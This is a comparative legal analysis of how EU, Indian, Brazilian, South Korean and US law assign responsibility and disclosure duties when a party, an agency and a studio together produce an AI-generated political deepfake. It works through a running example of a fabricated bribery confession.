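The regulation probably doesn't cover the company behind the video model, which sells a general computer service and usually doesn't know that a customer is making a political ad. Nobody at the company made a decision about this ad, although its software drew the rival's face and so arguably influenced the presentation more than anyone did. A company that sold a video tool specifically for campaigns might be covered, because it would specialise in political work and know what its customers were making.

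### Duties from the first contract to the published ad

Under Article 7 of Regulation 2024/900, an advertising firm must ask its client to declare whether the job is political. If a party hires an agency and the agency hires a studio, the agency asks the party and the studio asks the agency, which is responsible for the truth of its answer. A firm must challenge a declaration only if it is "manifestly erroneous", meaning that the mistake is plain from the ad, the client or the context without any research. For example, a studio that received a script attacking a named candidate could hardly accept a declaration that the ad was not political.

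Article 6(2) requires providers to make sure that their contracts allocate responsibility and secure complete and accurate information. This is in effect a compulsory flow-down clause. It gives the studio and the party a legal connection that they lack in the United States, because the studio's contract with the agency must secure the facts about the party. But the clause needs to cover only the information that the regulation calls for, so nobody has to ask whether AI will make the footage or whether the rival ever spoke the words.

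Each provider then keeps its own records for seven years, in machine-readable form (Article 9). They cover:

- the ad or campaign, and the service that the provider supplied
- the amount it invoiced, and the value of any benefits in kind
- whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside the EU
- the sponsor, and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor
- any election or legislative process to which the ad relates

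The studio would therefore have to record its $8,000 invoice and the party's name. Very small firms are exempt from this duty only if advertising is a marginal part of their business. A wedding videographer who made one campaign clip might qualify, but a studio whose main business is advertising would not. Exempt firms still have to meet the other duties.

Article 10 requires every provider to pass its records to the publisher, which uses them to produce two notices. The first is a label on the ad (Article 11). It must state that the item is a political ad, name the sponsor and whoever controls it, identify the election, disclose any targeting, and show where to find the second notice. The label must stay on the ad when others share it. The second is a longer transparency notice (Article 12), with details such as the sponsor's address, the dates of publication and the total sums the providers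 received.

If someone other than the sponsor paid, the transparency notice must also name them. Sharma found an arrangement in India in which a corporate donor pays a party's vendor for "consultancy services". Under the EU rules, that vendor would have to record the party as sponsor, and the publisher would have to name the donor as payer. Under the preamble, if people use an artificial contract to get round the rules, the duties fall on whoever provides the service in substance. These rules depend on the vendor keeping honest records, which a vendor willing to issue a false invoice may not do.

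Neither notice names the agency or the studio. Their fees appear only within a total, and the publisher must explain how it calculated that total. The explanation matters in the example because adding $50,000 and $8,000 would count the studio's money twice. An authority can demand the details from any provider, normally within eight working days, though smaller firms get longer. Under Article 17, journalists, authorised civil society groups, vetted researchers, election observers and political actors can also request the records, and a provider has up to a month to respond. Since a candidate is a political actor, the rival could request the agency's records. However, the rival would first have to find out which agency to ask, and the agency may give the sums as a range to protect its commercial interests.

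Member states may fine a sponsor or provider up to 6% of its annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. An agency with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €120,000, and a freelancer who earned €60,000 at most €3,600. Breaches of the main duties in the last month before a vote count as particularly serious. Authorities can also inspect business premises, publish the name of whoever is responsible, and order a provider to end a breach.

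Under the Government of Ireland's *European Union (Political Advertising) Regulations 2025* (2025), the electoral commission supervises most sponsors and providers, and the media regulator supervises platforms and broadcasters. Officers may enter premises, by reasonable force if necessary, if they have grounds to believe that someone prepared a political ad there and kept documents about it, and they may search the records. These premises could include an agency's office or a studio. Ireland gave firms a three-week grace period, to the end of October 2025.

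### A label with no line for AI

Neither the label nor the transparency notice has an entry for AI-made content. None of the five items Article 11 lists for the label, or the thirteen Article 12 lists for the notice, concerns how the pictures or sound were produced. Article 19 does require an advertiser who uses personal data to choose an online ad's audience to disclose whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the ad. A voter could therefore learn that AI had helped target the clip at her without learning that AI had generated the rival's face.

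The Commission also stresses that the regulation does not determine whether a political message is accurate. If the agency posted the clip with the party's name, the election and a complete transparency notice, the invented confession would comply with Regulation 2024/900. The rival could report a missing sponsor to the publisher, and in the last month before the vote a larger publisher would have 48 hours to deal with a complete report. The procedure would not cover a complaint that the rival never said the words.

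Without a new law, the Commission could require a political ad's transparency notice to state whether the ad contains synthetic media and which provider made it. Article 12(6) of Regulation 2024/900 lets the Commission add items to the notice in light of new technology if voters need them to understand the ad's wider context and aims. However, most viewers never open the notice, and adding this information to the ad's label would probably require the EU's legislators to amend Article 11.

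### Who is the deployer of a deepfake?

Article 50 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It places one duty on the company that supplies an AI system and another on the *deployer*, the person who uses it.

The supplier must make sure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark so that software can detect them as artificial. This mark is a basic form of content provenance that viewers do not see. Suppliers of open-source systems have this duty too, although the Act exempts them from many others.

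The deployer must clearly disclose that a deepfake is artificial by the time a person first sees or hears it. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic fakes of places, objects and events as well as people, so an AI-generated crowd at a real candidate's rally could count. The duty applies all year, regardless of intent or harm, and even if the depicted person consents. If an Italian politician commissioned a video like Manoj Tiwari's, the deployer would have to label it.

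There are two exceptions for deepfakes. The first covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The second is a lighter rule for work that is "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, whose maker must still disclose the use of AI but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Judge Mendez objected to California's compulsory notice because he thought it would ruin the satire, whereas the EU rule lets the satirist put the notice somewhere less intrusive, such as the credits. A party caught with a deepfake will be tempted to call it satire, but that claim should fail for the clip in the example, which is not "evidently" satirical because the agency designed it to pass as real footage.

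Under a separate rule for text, AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest must be disclosed as such unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An agency that drafts scripts with a chatbot and checks them, as many now do, will rarely have to tell voters that AI was used to write the text.

The Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. In its February 2025 guidelines on the Act's banned practices, the Commission explained authority as responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used. A company is therefore the deployer when its employee types the prompt. The definition is harder to apply when the person typing works for a different business.

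In the example, the studio has the strongest claim to be the deployer. It chose the model, held the account and controlled every prompt, and as an independent business it did not work under the agency's authority as an employee would. The agency also has a claim, because it decided that there should be a realistic clip of the rival and ordered it. That claim would be much stronger if the agency had specified the model or lent the studio its own account. The party is the least likely deployer, because it approved a script without knowing that anyone would use AI. Any of the three becomes the deployer if its own staff generate the clip. The agency may therefore be the usual deployer for attack ads, since the evidence from India suggests that agencies often make such clips themselves.

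If the studio is the deployer, the duty to disclose falls on someone who does not publish the content. The studio can write "AI-generated" across the picture, but the agency can crop the words out before posting. The studio would then have a good defence, because it disclosed everything it could in the file it delivered. The agency would argue that it used only an ordinary video editor, not an AI system. A court could find the agency responsible as a joint deployer, but that stretches the meaning of "using". Until a court or the Commission resolves the point, the agency's contract with the studio matters more than Article 50. That contract should require the studio to put a label in the file, and the party's contract with the agency should forbid anyone to remove it.

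Penalties under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the cap is the lower of the two, so the freelancer who earned €60,000 could be fined at most €1,800.

### The code of practice and the new dates

The AI Act directs the Commission's AI Office to encourage codes of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts published a first draft in December 2025, with separate parts for suppliers of AI systems and deployers. It proposed that deployers use a common EU icon, with a short abbreviation such as "AI" in the meantime. Signing the code is voluntary, and a code cannot change the Act's definition of a deployer. The Commission also undertook to write guidelines on Article 50, which are better suited to addressing chains of contractors because they can explain how authorities should interpret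 the definition.

The deployer's duty to label deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, did not change that date, but it gave suppliers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. EU law therefore imposed no general duty to label deepfakes in elections held before August 2026, even if the ad needed a political label.

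The Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk AI for longer, and they now apply to most listed uses from 2 December 2027. The list includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. An ordinary video model is not intended for this, but an AI caller that an agency built to persuade individual voters would be much more likely to be covered. From that date, the agency could owe far heavier duties, including risk management and human oversight.

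### The example under both laws

In this example, the agency posts the clip on an account it runs during a member state's national election in late 2026, without a political or AI label. The table is based on the assumption that the studio is a separate business using its own subscription.

| | Regulation 2024/900 | Article 50 of the AI Act | Likely breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Sponsor | Not the deployer | None, if it gave the agency true information |
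| Agency | Provider and publisher | Deployer only on a broad reading | No political label and no transparency notice |
| Studio | Provider | Deployer | No AI label; also any failure to keep records |
| Model provider | Probably outside, as an ancillary service | Must mark the output | None, if the file carried the mark |
| Platform | Outside, unless someone pays it to promote the clip | No labelling duty | None |

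The party faces the least legal risk under the two EU laws, although it paid for the clip and approved the false words. Under Washington State law, it would have to pay the rival damages regardless of what it knew. The EU laws put the risk on the agency and the studio, which are closer to the breach but easier to replace and often poorer. The rival can still sue the party under national law on defamation or the use of a person's image, and the party's approval of the script would be the best evidence in that case.

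If the party had posted the clip on its own account, the agency would not be a publisher and the regulation would not require the political label. The studio would still have to apply an AI label. If the agency had paid a platform to promote the clip, the platform would also be a publisher and would have to stop the ad if it could not obtain the missing information.

Regulation 2024/900 applies wherever the provider is based if people in the EU see the ad, and a provider with no office in the EU must appoint a legal representative there. The AI Act also covers foreign deployers if their output is used in the EU. A studio in Rajasthan that made a clip for a French party would have the same duties as one in Lyon, but a French regulator would find it much harder to collect a fine from the Rajasthan studio.

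### Can a member state require its own AI label?

Article 4 of Regulation 2024/900 probably prevents a member state from changing this result with a law like Florida's or Washington's, making the sponsor responsible for an AI label on every political ad. Member states may not keep or introduce diverging rules "on grounds related to the transparency of political advertising". According to the preamble, this excludes stricter rules as well as weaker ones, though firms may offer extra information voluntarily. An AI label looks very much like a transparency measure because it tells voters something about the ad. The Commission's power to add items to the notice also suggests that the legislators wanted such additions to be made at EU level.

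A government could still defend its rule as a protection against deception or the theft of a person's likeness, because Article 2 leaves the content of ads and the conduct of campaigns to other laws. It could also point to Article 50(6) of the AI Act, which preserves other national transparency duties for deployers. But that provision only prevents Article 50 from displacing national rules. It does not override Article 4 of a different regulation, and it refers to deployers, whereas the proposed law would apply to sponsors.

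In *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for a European Parliament committee, Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) describe the two EU laws as broadly complementary. They warn that overlapping duties and enforcement structures could cause confusion, and call for more guidance.

The safest national law would be one that isn't specific to political advertising. In 2025 Italy made it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by handing over, publishing or spreading, without their consent, AI-faked images, video or voices that could pass as genuine. The offence protects the person depicted and applies to every kind of deepfake, so Article 4 is unlikely to affect it. It also suits a chain of contractors, because a studio that delivers a fake to an agency has handed it over even if the studio never publishes it. A labelling requirement that applied only to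 political ads would probably fail if an agency challenged it, although the Court of Justice has yet to rule on this.

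## How do India, Brazil and South Korea assign responsibility?

India, Brazil and South Korea have each adopted rules for AI-made campaign content, but they assign the main duty differently. India's Election Commission directs its rules at political parties. Brazil's electoral court pursues whoever is responsible for an ad, and any candidate who knew about it. South Korea makes it a crime for anyone to make or share a realistic election deepfake in the 90 days before a vote. A party that leaves the work to an agency is most likely to avoid responsibility in India and least likely to in Brazil.

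### India's advisories to parties

The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, has issued three advisories on synthetic media. The first came on 6 May 2024, during a general election, after petitioners went to the Delhi High Court about deepfakes. Its accompanying press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), directed parties not to publish deepfakes, to remove any within three hours of learning of them, and to "warn the person responsible in their party". Even this mild sanction does not apply to an outside agency, which is not in the party. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, adds that the Commission neither set up a channel for reporting deepfakes to parties nor defined what counted as notice.

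According to The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025), the advisory of 16 January 2025 added a requirement that parties put labels such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content" on any material that AI had generated or significantly altered.

The most detailed advisory, dated 24 October 2025, requires a label that covers at least 10% of an image or runs through the first 10% of an audio clip. On video, the label must appear at the top of the screen. Campaigns may not use a person's face or voice without consent in a way that could mislead voters. The caption or metadata must also give the "name of entity responsible for its generation", as quoted in The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) reports that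 parties must keep internal records of all their AI-generated campaign material, with creator details and timestamps, and show them to the Commission on request.

The duty to keep records comes closest to reaching the chain of suppliers. To record who created a clip, a party must ask its agency, which may have to ask its studio. In the running example, the party would have had to ask the one question it avoided. But the advisory leaves open whether the creator is the studio that ran the model or the agency that ordered the clip. The party also keeps the records to itself unless the Commission asks for them, and a party that keeps none faces no fixed fine.

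### Why the advisories stop at the party

The Commission's authority comes from Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections. India's Supreme Court has held that the Commission may use this power to fill gaps that Parliament has left. The Commission also relies on the Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign rules that parties have agreed to follow but Parliament has never enacted.

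The Commission's strongest penalty for a disobedient party comes from a 1968 order on election symbols, which lets it suspend or withdraw the party's official recognition and with it the right to a reserved ballot symbol. Agencies have no such recognition. The Commission does not license or register campaign consultants, and it cannot fine them. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) lists "campaign representatives" among those the October advisory addresses. An agency that posts on a party's behalf could be one and so have a duty under the advisory, but the Commission would still have no penalty of its own to impose. India does directly regulate one type of campaign supplier, printers, who must put their names on election pamphlets.

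Another gap in the October rule is that its three-hour deadline for taking down misleading content applies only to a party's official accounts. Varahe Analytics, the BJP's consultancy, allegedly ran a network of proxy pages, and the deadline does not cover clips on such pages. Posts on ordinary accounts also do not need the advance certification that India requires for political ads in electronic media. According to *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), a set of training slides from Delhi's Chief Electoral Officer, material on a party's or candidate's own social media pages does not count as political advertising.

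### Consent under India's 1951 Act

Indian politicians face a greater risk from the Representation of the People Act 1951, which lists "corrupt practices" for which a High Court can cancel a winner's election. Section 123(4) covers publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. It applies only if the publisher does not believe the statement is true and the statement is reasonably calculated to harm the candidate's chances. A fake clip of a rival confessing to taking bribes would qualify, but one of a rival promising to double a tax probably would not, because courts distinguish personal conduct from political positions.

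The Act covers only publications by the candidate, the candidate's agents, and anyone else who publishes with the consent of the candidate or the *election agent*, the person the candidate formally appoints to manage the campaign. A party cannot commit this corrupt practice in its own name. If party headquarters hired the agency and the local candidate never saw the script, the person challenging the result must prove that the candidate or the election agent consented.

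Indian judges may infer consent from the circumstances, but they demand proof close to the criminal standard. In *Charan Lal Sahu v. Giani Zail Singh* (1983), a dispute over a presidential election, the Supreme Court distinguished consent from connivance because only consent necessarily implies that two people are of one mind. A candidate who suspects that headquarters is planning misconduct and ignores it therefore has a reasonable defence.

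A candidate who hires the agency personally is in a weaker position. The Act's definition of an agent includes anyone who acts as one in connection with the election with the candidate's consent, and a campaign consultancy probably qualifies. If it does, the challenger does not have to show that the candidate approved the particular clip, but must show that it materially affected the result. The candidate can still keep the seat by proving that the agency acted against orders, that the candidate and election agent took all reasonable steps to prevent corrupt practices, and that the election was otherwise clean. If the candidate did consent to the clip, the court must cancel the election whether or not the clip changed any votes.

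The court also names anyone else it finds guilty of the corrupt practice, and the President can then bar them from standing or voting for up to six years. This is a modest punishment for a consultant who had no plans to stand. A separate offence in India's criminal code can apply directly to the agency. It punishes anyone who publishes a knowingly false statement about a candidate's character to influence an election, but only with a fine.

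### The 2026 changes to India's IT Rules

India's IT ministry has placed separate duties on technology companies. The IT Rules of 2021 set the conditions under which platforms keep their immunity for what users post. An amendment in force since 20 February 2026 covers synthetic audio and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether a clip is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the clip if it is synthetic. A service that lets customers generate such clips must label them and embed provenance data where technically feasible. Platforms have three hours to obey a removal order from the government or a court, down from 36.

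The ministry's draft of October 2025 proposed a label covering 10% of the image. The Commission adopted a similar figure for parties two days later, but the ministry dropped its own figure from the final rules. Waghre also notes that the IT Rules govern intermediaries, meaning companies that carry other people's material, and that an AI tool that generates material may not be one. This doubt about the draft could matter in court.

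In the example, the model provider would have to label the clip when generating it, and the agency would have to answer truthfully when the platform asked about the clip. If the agency lied, it would risk its account, but the amendment gives the platform no reason to look beyond the account to the party or the studio. If the studio ran an open-source model on its own computer, there would be no provider to add the label.

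### Brazil's ban on deepfakes

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) judges election disputes and writes the detailed rules for each election. Its *Resolução nº 23.732*, adopted before the 2024 municipal elections, bans synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice in order to harm or favour a candidate. The ban applies whether the person is living, dead or fictitious, and even if the person has agreed, so Manoj Tiwari's video of himself speaking Haryanvi would be illegal in Brazil.

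Campaigns may still use other AI-generated content if they label it. The "responsável pela propaganda", the person responsible for the ad, must disclose that the content is artificial and which technology produced it. Neither EU law nor most American state laws require campaigns to identify the technology. The resolution exempts touch-ups to picture or sound quality, logos, and the common campaign montage that puts a candidate and an ally in one photograph. Campaigns may use a labelled chatbot or avatar, but not one that simulates a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

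The line between banned and labelled content is not clear. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, Coura, Liz and Gomes, three Brazilian specialists in election law, argue that the rules treat similar content inconsistently, because generative AI can now create from scratch what deepfake makers once needed a real video to produce. Read literally, the ban on fictitious people would cover an AI-generated shopper complaining about prices. The ban covers only audio and video, so a campaign can use AI-generated still images of people if it labels them and they do not spread falsehoods.

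### What a Brazilian candidate must have known

Brazilian law makes it hard for a party to blame its contractor. Article 241 of the Electoral Code makes parties responsible for all election advertising and jointly liable for the excesses of their candidates and supporters. The TSE's rules also require parties and candidates to check that the content they use is reliable, including content from third parties. Most American state laws lack this duty to make reasonable enquiries. The party in the example breached it simply by approving words without checking whether the rival had ever spoken them.

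Fines come from the Elections Law of 1997. It allows a court to fine whoever disseminated the unlawful content between R$5,000 and R$30,000, at most a few thousand dollars. The court can also fine the candidate who benefited, but only with proof of *prior knowledge*. There are two ways to prove it if the candidate was not responsible for the ad:

- the candidate received notice of the ad and did not remove or correct it within 48 hours
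- the circumstances make it impossible that the candidate did not know

In Brazil, a candidate's liability depends on whether they knew about the ad, even if they did not know that AI had made it. A candidate who had approved the script and was waiting for the finished clip could not avoid a fine by claiming not to know how the studio would make it. Under Minnesota's law, by contrast, liability depends on what the defendant knew about the deepfake itself.

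The TSE has also made violations of the ban easier to prove. The TSE (2026) upheld a fine against Evandro Leitão for sharing a video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift and other celebrities appeared to endorse his 2024 campaign for mayor of Fortaleza. It described the ban as "objective" in nature and explained that the accuser need not show that the video could mislead voters. Leitão had spread the video himself, so the court did not have to decide how much a candidate must know about someone else's post.

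The Elections Law forbids the TSE to create its own penalties. In this decision, the court based the fine on a provision about anonymous posts, a broad reading that defence lawyers could reasonably dispute.

### Losing a candidacy or a seat

Under the 2024 resolution, breaching the deepfake ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. A court must first hold a separate investigation, although the resolution read alone suggests that the penalty is automatic. The court weighs the gravity of the circumstances, not whether the deepfake changed the result. A parallel resolution on election offences, which the TSE (2026) revised in March, classes unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media, but as abuse of political and economic power only if the circumstances justify it.

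Under Brazil's law on ineligibility, a candidate who benefited from a serious abuse can lose the seat, even without prior knowledge of it, because voters chose under unfair conditions. An eight-year bar on standing for office applies only to people who took part in the abuse or contributed to it. If an agency ran a large deepfake campaign in secret, the candidate could therefore lose the seat but remain free to stand again, while the agency's director would be barred. Courts require strong evidence before they overturn an election, and a single clip might not be serious enough.

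### Brazil's 2026 revision

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously approved changes to its election rules on 2 March 2026, ahead of October's general election. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bans new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the content is labelled. Platforms that sell political promotion must give advertisers a field to declare AI use. The resolution is also one of the few election rules to place duties so directly on AI providers, whose systems must not recommend candidates or generate sexual images of them, even if a user asks.

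The most important change for agencies and their clients is a new rule on evidence. If digital manipulation is too hard for the accuser to prove, a judge may shift the burden to the defendant, who must then show that the content was lawful. This means explaining how and at which stages of production AI was used, and showing that the information is true. The party in the example could do neither without the studio's help. Not asking how the agency would make the clip is a useful defence in Minnesota, but it would leave a Brazilian party without evidence to give the judge. A careful party will now require its agency to keep production records and to get them from any studio the agency hires.

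The revision also repeats an Electoral Code offence that covers anyone who "produz, oferece ou vende" (produces, offers or sells) a video with untrue content about parties or candidates, so a studio can commit the offence without publishing anything. The penalty is two months to a year in prison or a fine, and it rises if the content spreads online. Prosecutors must prove intent, so a studio that honestly believed it was recreating a genuine quotation would have a defence.

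ARTIGO 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, compared the draft revision with the final text. It credited the court with adopting suggestions from the public consultation but warned that the final text had some ambiguous provisions and left gaps for the electoral courts to resolve.

### South Korea's ban on everyone

South Korea's National Assembly added Article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act in December 2023. From 90 days before an election until election day, no one may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-generated sound, images or video for election campaigning if they are "difficult to distinguish from reality" (translation from Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions*, 2025). The ban covers almost every step from production to distribution, so a studio that only makes the file is as exposed to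 liability as an agency that posts it or a supporter who passes it on.

Before the 90-day ban begins, campaigners may use deepfakes if they label them in the form that the National Election Commission prescribes. During the ban, a label is no defence. The Commission's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook on election law, explains that what careful study or background knowledge would reveal does not count in the test of realism. It also advises people to delete existing online deepfakes before the ban begins.

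The casebook draws several limits that matter to agencies:

- Text alone is not covered, so an agency can still write scripts with a chatbot.
- Ordinary manual editing, as in basic Photoshop, is not covered, though the AI functions in professional versions may be.
- A party may use deepfakes for routine activities that do not amount to campaigning.
- Members of parliament may use them to report on their own work, but a third party who publicises that work with a deepfake is campaigning and breaks the ban.

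Under the last rule, a video could be lawful if a member issued it but criminal if her consultant released it on his own account.

South Korea's Public Official Election Act (*공직선거법*) punishes deepfake offences with up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Winners lose their seats if a court fines them at least 1 million won for an offence under the Act, so the smallest ordinary fine for a deepfake is ten times the threshold for losing the seat. This rule applies only if the winner is convicted. A winner can also lose the seat if a campaign manager commits certain offences, such as bribery, but deepfakes are not among them. A candidate who did not know what the agency was doing therefore keeps the seat, whereas a Brazilian candidate in the same position could lose it.

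The Act applies to everyone, but prosecutors must show that the defendant acted for the purpose of campaigning and knew, or accepted the possibility, that the material was of the banned kind. The studio clearly did, but the party official who approved the script might not have. An older offence, Article 250, covers the official. It punishes anyone who, in order to defeat a candidate, publishes false facts about that candidate "or causes them to be published". The official knew that the rival had never spoken the lines, so the use of AI makes no difference. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 5 million to 30 million won, and the minimum fine rises to 10 million won if the publisher used a deepfake without the required label. Article 260 also allows a court to fine a party or company for false statements that its staff publish in the course of its business, unless it supervised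 them with due care.

Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court in October 2025 to strike down Article 82-8. It objected that the ban applies regardless of truth, consent or labelling, and that it treats people who share a clip as harshly as its creator. These are fair criticisms. Before the June 2025 presidential election, the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported a warning from the National Election Commission that voters could commit the offence by making a deepfake of a candidate they supported. Open Net Korea also argued that the offence of publishing false facts already covers harmful deepfakes. The running example supports this argument in the party's case, because Article 250 is the provision most likely to apply to the party. The government has shown no sign of relaxing the ban. Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026) quotes the interior minister's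 warning, weeks before the June local elections, that AI campaigning was illegal with or without a label.

### The example in the three countries

Suppose the agency posts the clip on its own account 30 days before the vote. In the clip, the rival appears to confess to taking bribes. The party's candidate in that race has not seen the script.

| | India | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Breaks the advisories on labels and records; no set fine | Liable for the ad; must explain how AI was used if the judge shifts the burden | Officials liable for causing the publication of false facts; the party itself may be fined |
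| Candidate | Safe without proof of consent | Fined only with prior knowledge; can lose the seat if the abuse is grave | Safe without personal guilt |
| Agency | A possible fine for a false statement; no sanction from the Election Commission | Fined for disseminating the clip; possible prosecution | Up to seven years in prison |
| Studio | No duty under the advisories | Possible prosecution for producing and selling the video | Up to seven years in prison |

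In India, outsourcing protects both the party and the candidate. The Commission's rules apply to the party but carry little punishment. A politician can lose the seat under the Act, but only if the candidate consented, and party headquarters can leave the candidate out of the discussion. Each additional layer between the candidate and the clip makes consent harder to prove. Storing creator details would help an investigator only if the party kept honest records of a clip it would rather not be linked to.

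South Korea's rules leave a narrower gap. Suppose the agency had instead recreated words that the rival really said, as Senate Republicans did with Chuck Schumer. No one would have published a false quotation, so a case under Article 250 would be much weaker. The agency and the studio would still have committed a serious crime under Article 82-8, but the party officials could argue that they had expected an actor or plain text on a screen. The agency and the studio would then bear all the risk of a method their client never asked about.

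Of the three countries, Brazil gives the sponsor the least room to avoid responsibility, because the party answers for its advertising whoever makes it and must be able to account for how it was made. The drawback is that Brazil's ban also covers harmless and consensual uses of synthetic video. A candidate cannot have a synthetic video of herself made, even with a prominent label, to address voters in a language she does not speak or to avoid the cost of a film crew.

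## Must the public be told who made an ad?

In most places a voter can find out who paid for a political ad but not which firm made it. Three kinds of disclosure partly fill this gap. Spending reports list the firms that a campaign paid. Imprint laws require names on the ad itself, and in Britain and India a leaflet must name its printer. Provenance laws require a file to contain data about its origin.

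### Federal reports stop at the agency

US federal political committees must report the name and address of everyone they pay more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. FEC rules accept one-word purposes such as "media" or "polling" and reject only vague ones such as "miscellaneous". A committee that bought a deepfake may therefore report the purpose as "media" and need not mention AI.

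The harder question is who counts as the payee when an agency spends a committee's money on other firms. In their 2022 *Statement of Reasons*, the three Republican commissioners, Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor, point out that neither the Federal Election Campaign Act nor the FEC's regulations answer it. The FEC's main guidance is a 1983 opinion in which it told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list the firms its media consultant paid to carry out the contract. The consultant was a separate business, shared no staff with the campaign, had negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients.

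The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, treats the facts of the Mondale opinion as a test. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group argues that a vendor that fails the test is an extension of the committee, and that the committee must list the firms behind the vendor. Dickerson and colleagues think the opinion applies only to its own facts. They would require the names of suppliers only if the first payee is a "mere conduit" that passes on money and takes no part in the work.

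Both sides agree about Louis "Woody" Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign. Jenkins hired a phone-bank company with links to the white supremacist David Duke, and Duke's name appeared on voters' caller ID. To keep the company off his campaign finance reports, Jenkins paid it through his media firm, which had nothing to do with the calls. The FEC treated this as a knowing and wilful violation.

In the running example, by contrast, the agency did real work for its money by writing the script, ordering the clip and posting it. If the agency is also independent of the party, the party can leave the studio off the federal report on either reading without breaking a reporting rule.

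### The American Made Media complaint

The two readings conflicted over Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, which bought much of its advertising through a Delaware company called American Made Media Consultants. Between April 2018 and December 2020, Trump's campaign committee reported paying the company about $519 million, and a joint fundraising committee reported paying it about $255 million. The committees listed purposes such as "placed media" and "online advertising" but not the firms that American Made Media paid in turn. The only other federal committee to report paying the company was the Republican National Committee, which spent about $141,000.

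In July 2020 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that the arrangement hid payments to suppliers and staff. It had a good argument under the Mondale opinion, because the company's president and treasurer, Sean Dollman, also worked for the campaign. The committees replied that the company was a separate legal entity with its own lawyers, could take other clients, and hired and managed its suppliers itself.

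The FEC's lawyers largely sided with the complaint. Their *First General Counsel's Report* recommended finding "reason to believe" that the committees had misreported their payees, which is the threshold for an investigation. In May 2022 the commissioners split 3–3 on this recommendation, then voted 4–2 to close the file. Dickerson and colleagues, who had voted no, objected that key allegations rested on press reports with anonymous sources. They also listed earlier campaigns that had used similar companies without trouble, including Ronald Reagan's in 1984 and Bill Clinton's in 1996. Their Democratic colleague Weintraub countered in her *Supplemental Statement of Reasons* that fewer than a majority of commissioners had voted to dismiss the matter.

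The Campaign Legal Center sued and lost. A federal appeals court held in January 2024 that judges could not review the dismissal, because the three commissioners had relied partly on their discretion over which cases to pursue (FEC, 2024). No court has therefore decided whether the campaign should have listed the suppliers. Agency lawyers can point to $774 million of spending that went through one company without a penalty.

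The question came up again in May 2026, when the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint against American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs in a network that AI industry investors have funded to oppose regulation. More than 94% of each group's spending had gone to a single new company, Summit Ridge Media Group in one case and Lantern Production Consultants in the other. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The Center reported finding no website for either company and no client outside the network. Together the companies had received more than $10.5 million for services ranging from polling to television ads.

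These are allegations, and the evidence is circumstantial. The new complaint looks at least as strong as the 2020 one under the Mondale test, because two companies with no visible outside clients are hard to describe as independent. It has a gap under the conduit test, because nobody has shown that the companies did no work. The FEC lacked the quorum to settle the matter before the midterms. The complaint doesn't concern deepfakes, but if a committee commissioned one through such a company, its report would contain the same single line.

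The Campaign Legal Center argues that voters have a right to know how campaigns spend money, and that knowing suppliers' names helps investigators spot illegal coordination between a candidate and a super PAC that share a supplier. In 2021 it asked the FEC to write a broader rule on suppliers. The request had a drawback, because the three commissioners then cited it as a sign that the existing rule was uncertain.

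### California and Washington name the suppliers

Two states have explicit rules on this question, which the FEC lacks. Under California's *Government Code section 84303*, if an agency spends $500 or more on behalf of a candidate or committee, the campaign must report the payment as if it had paid directly. Ordinary overheads are exempt. A subcontractor must give the details to the agency, which must pass them to the campaign at least three working days before the report is due, or within 24 hours for late independent spending.

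The state's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, decides which payments must be reported. Its *Reporting of Expenditures by an Agent or Independent Contractor* (2021) includes payments for designing or managing advertising, for advertising space and for polls, but excludes what an agency pays its own employees. A *Candidate Information Guide* for California campaigns adds production costs and robocalls. These rules clearly cover the studio's $8,000.

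Cheap AI tools weaken a disclosure rule with a spending threshold. The cloned voices and avatars that Divyendra Singh Jadoun sold to Indian campaigns cost enough to meet the $500 threshold. A month's subscription to a video generator usually would not, and an agency could call it overhead even if it did. If an agency employee used such a subscription to make a clip, California's report would list only the agency. This gap is serious if agencies often make attack clips themselves.

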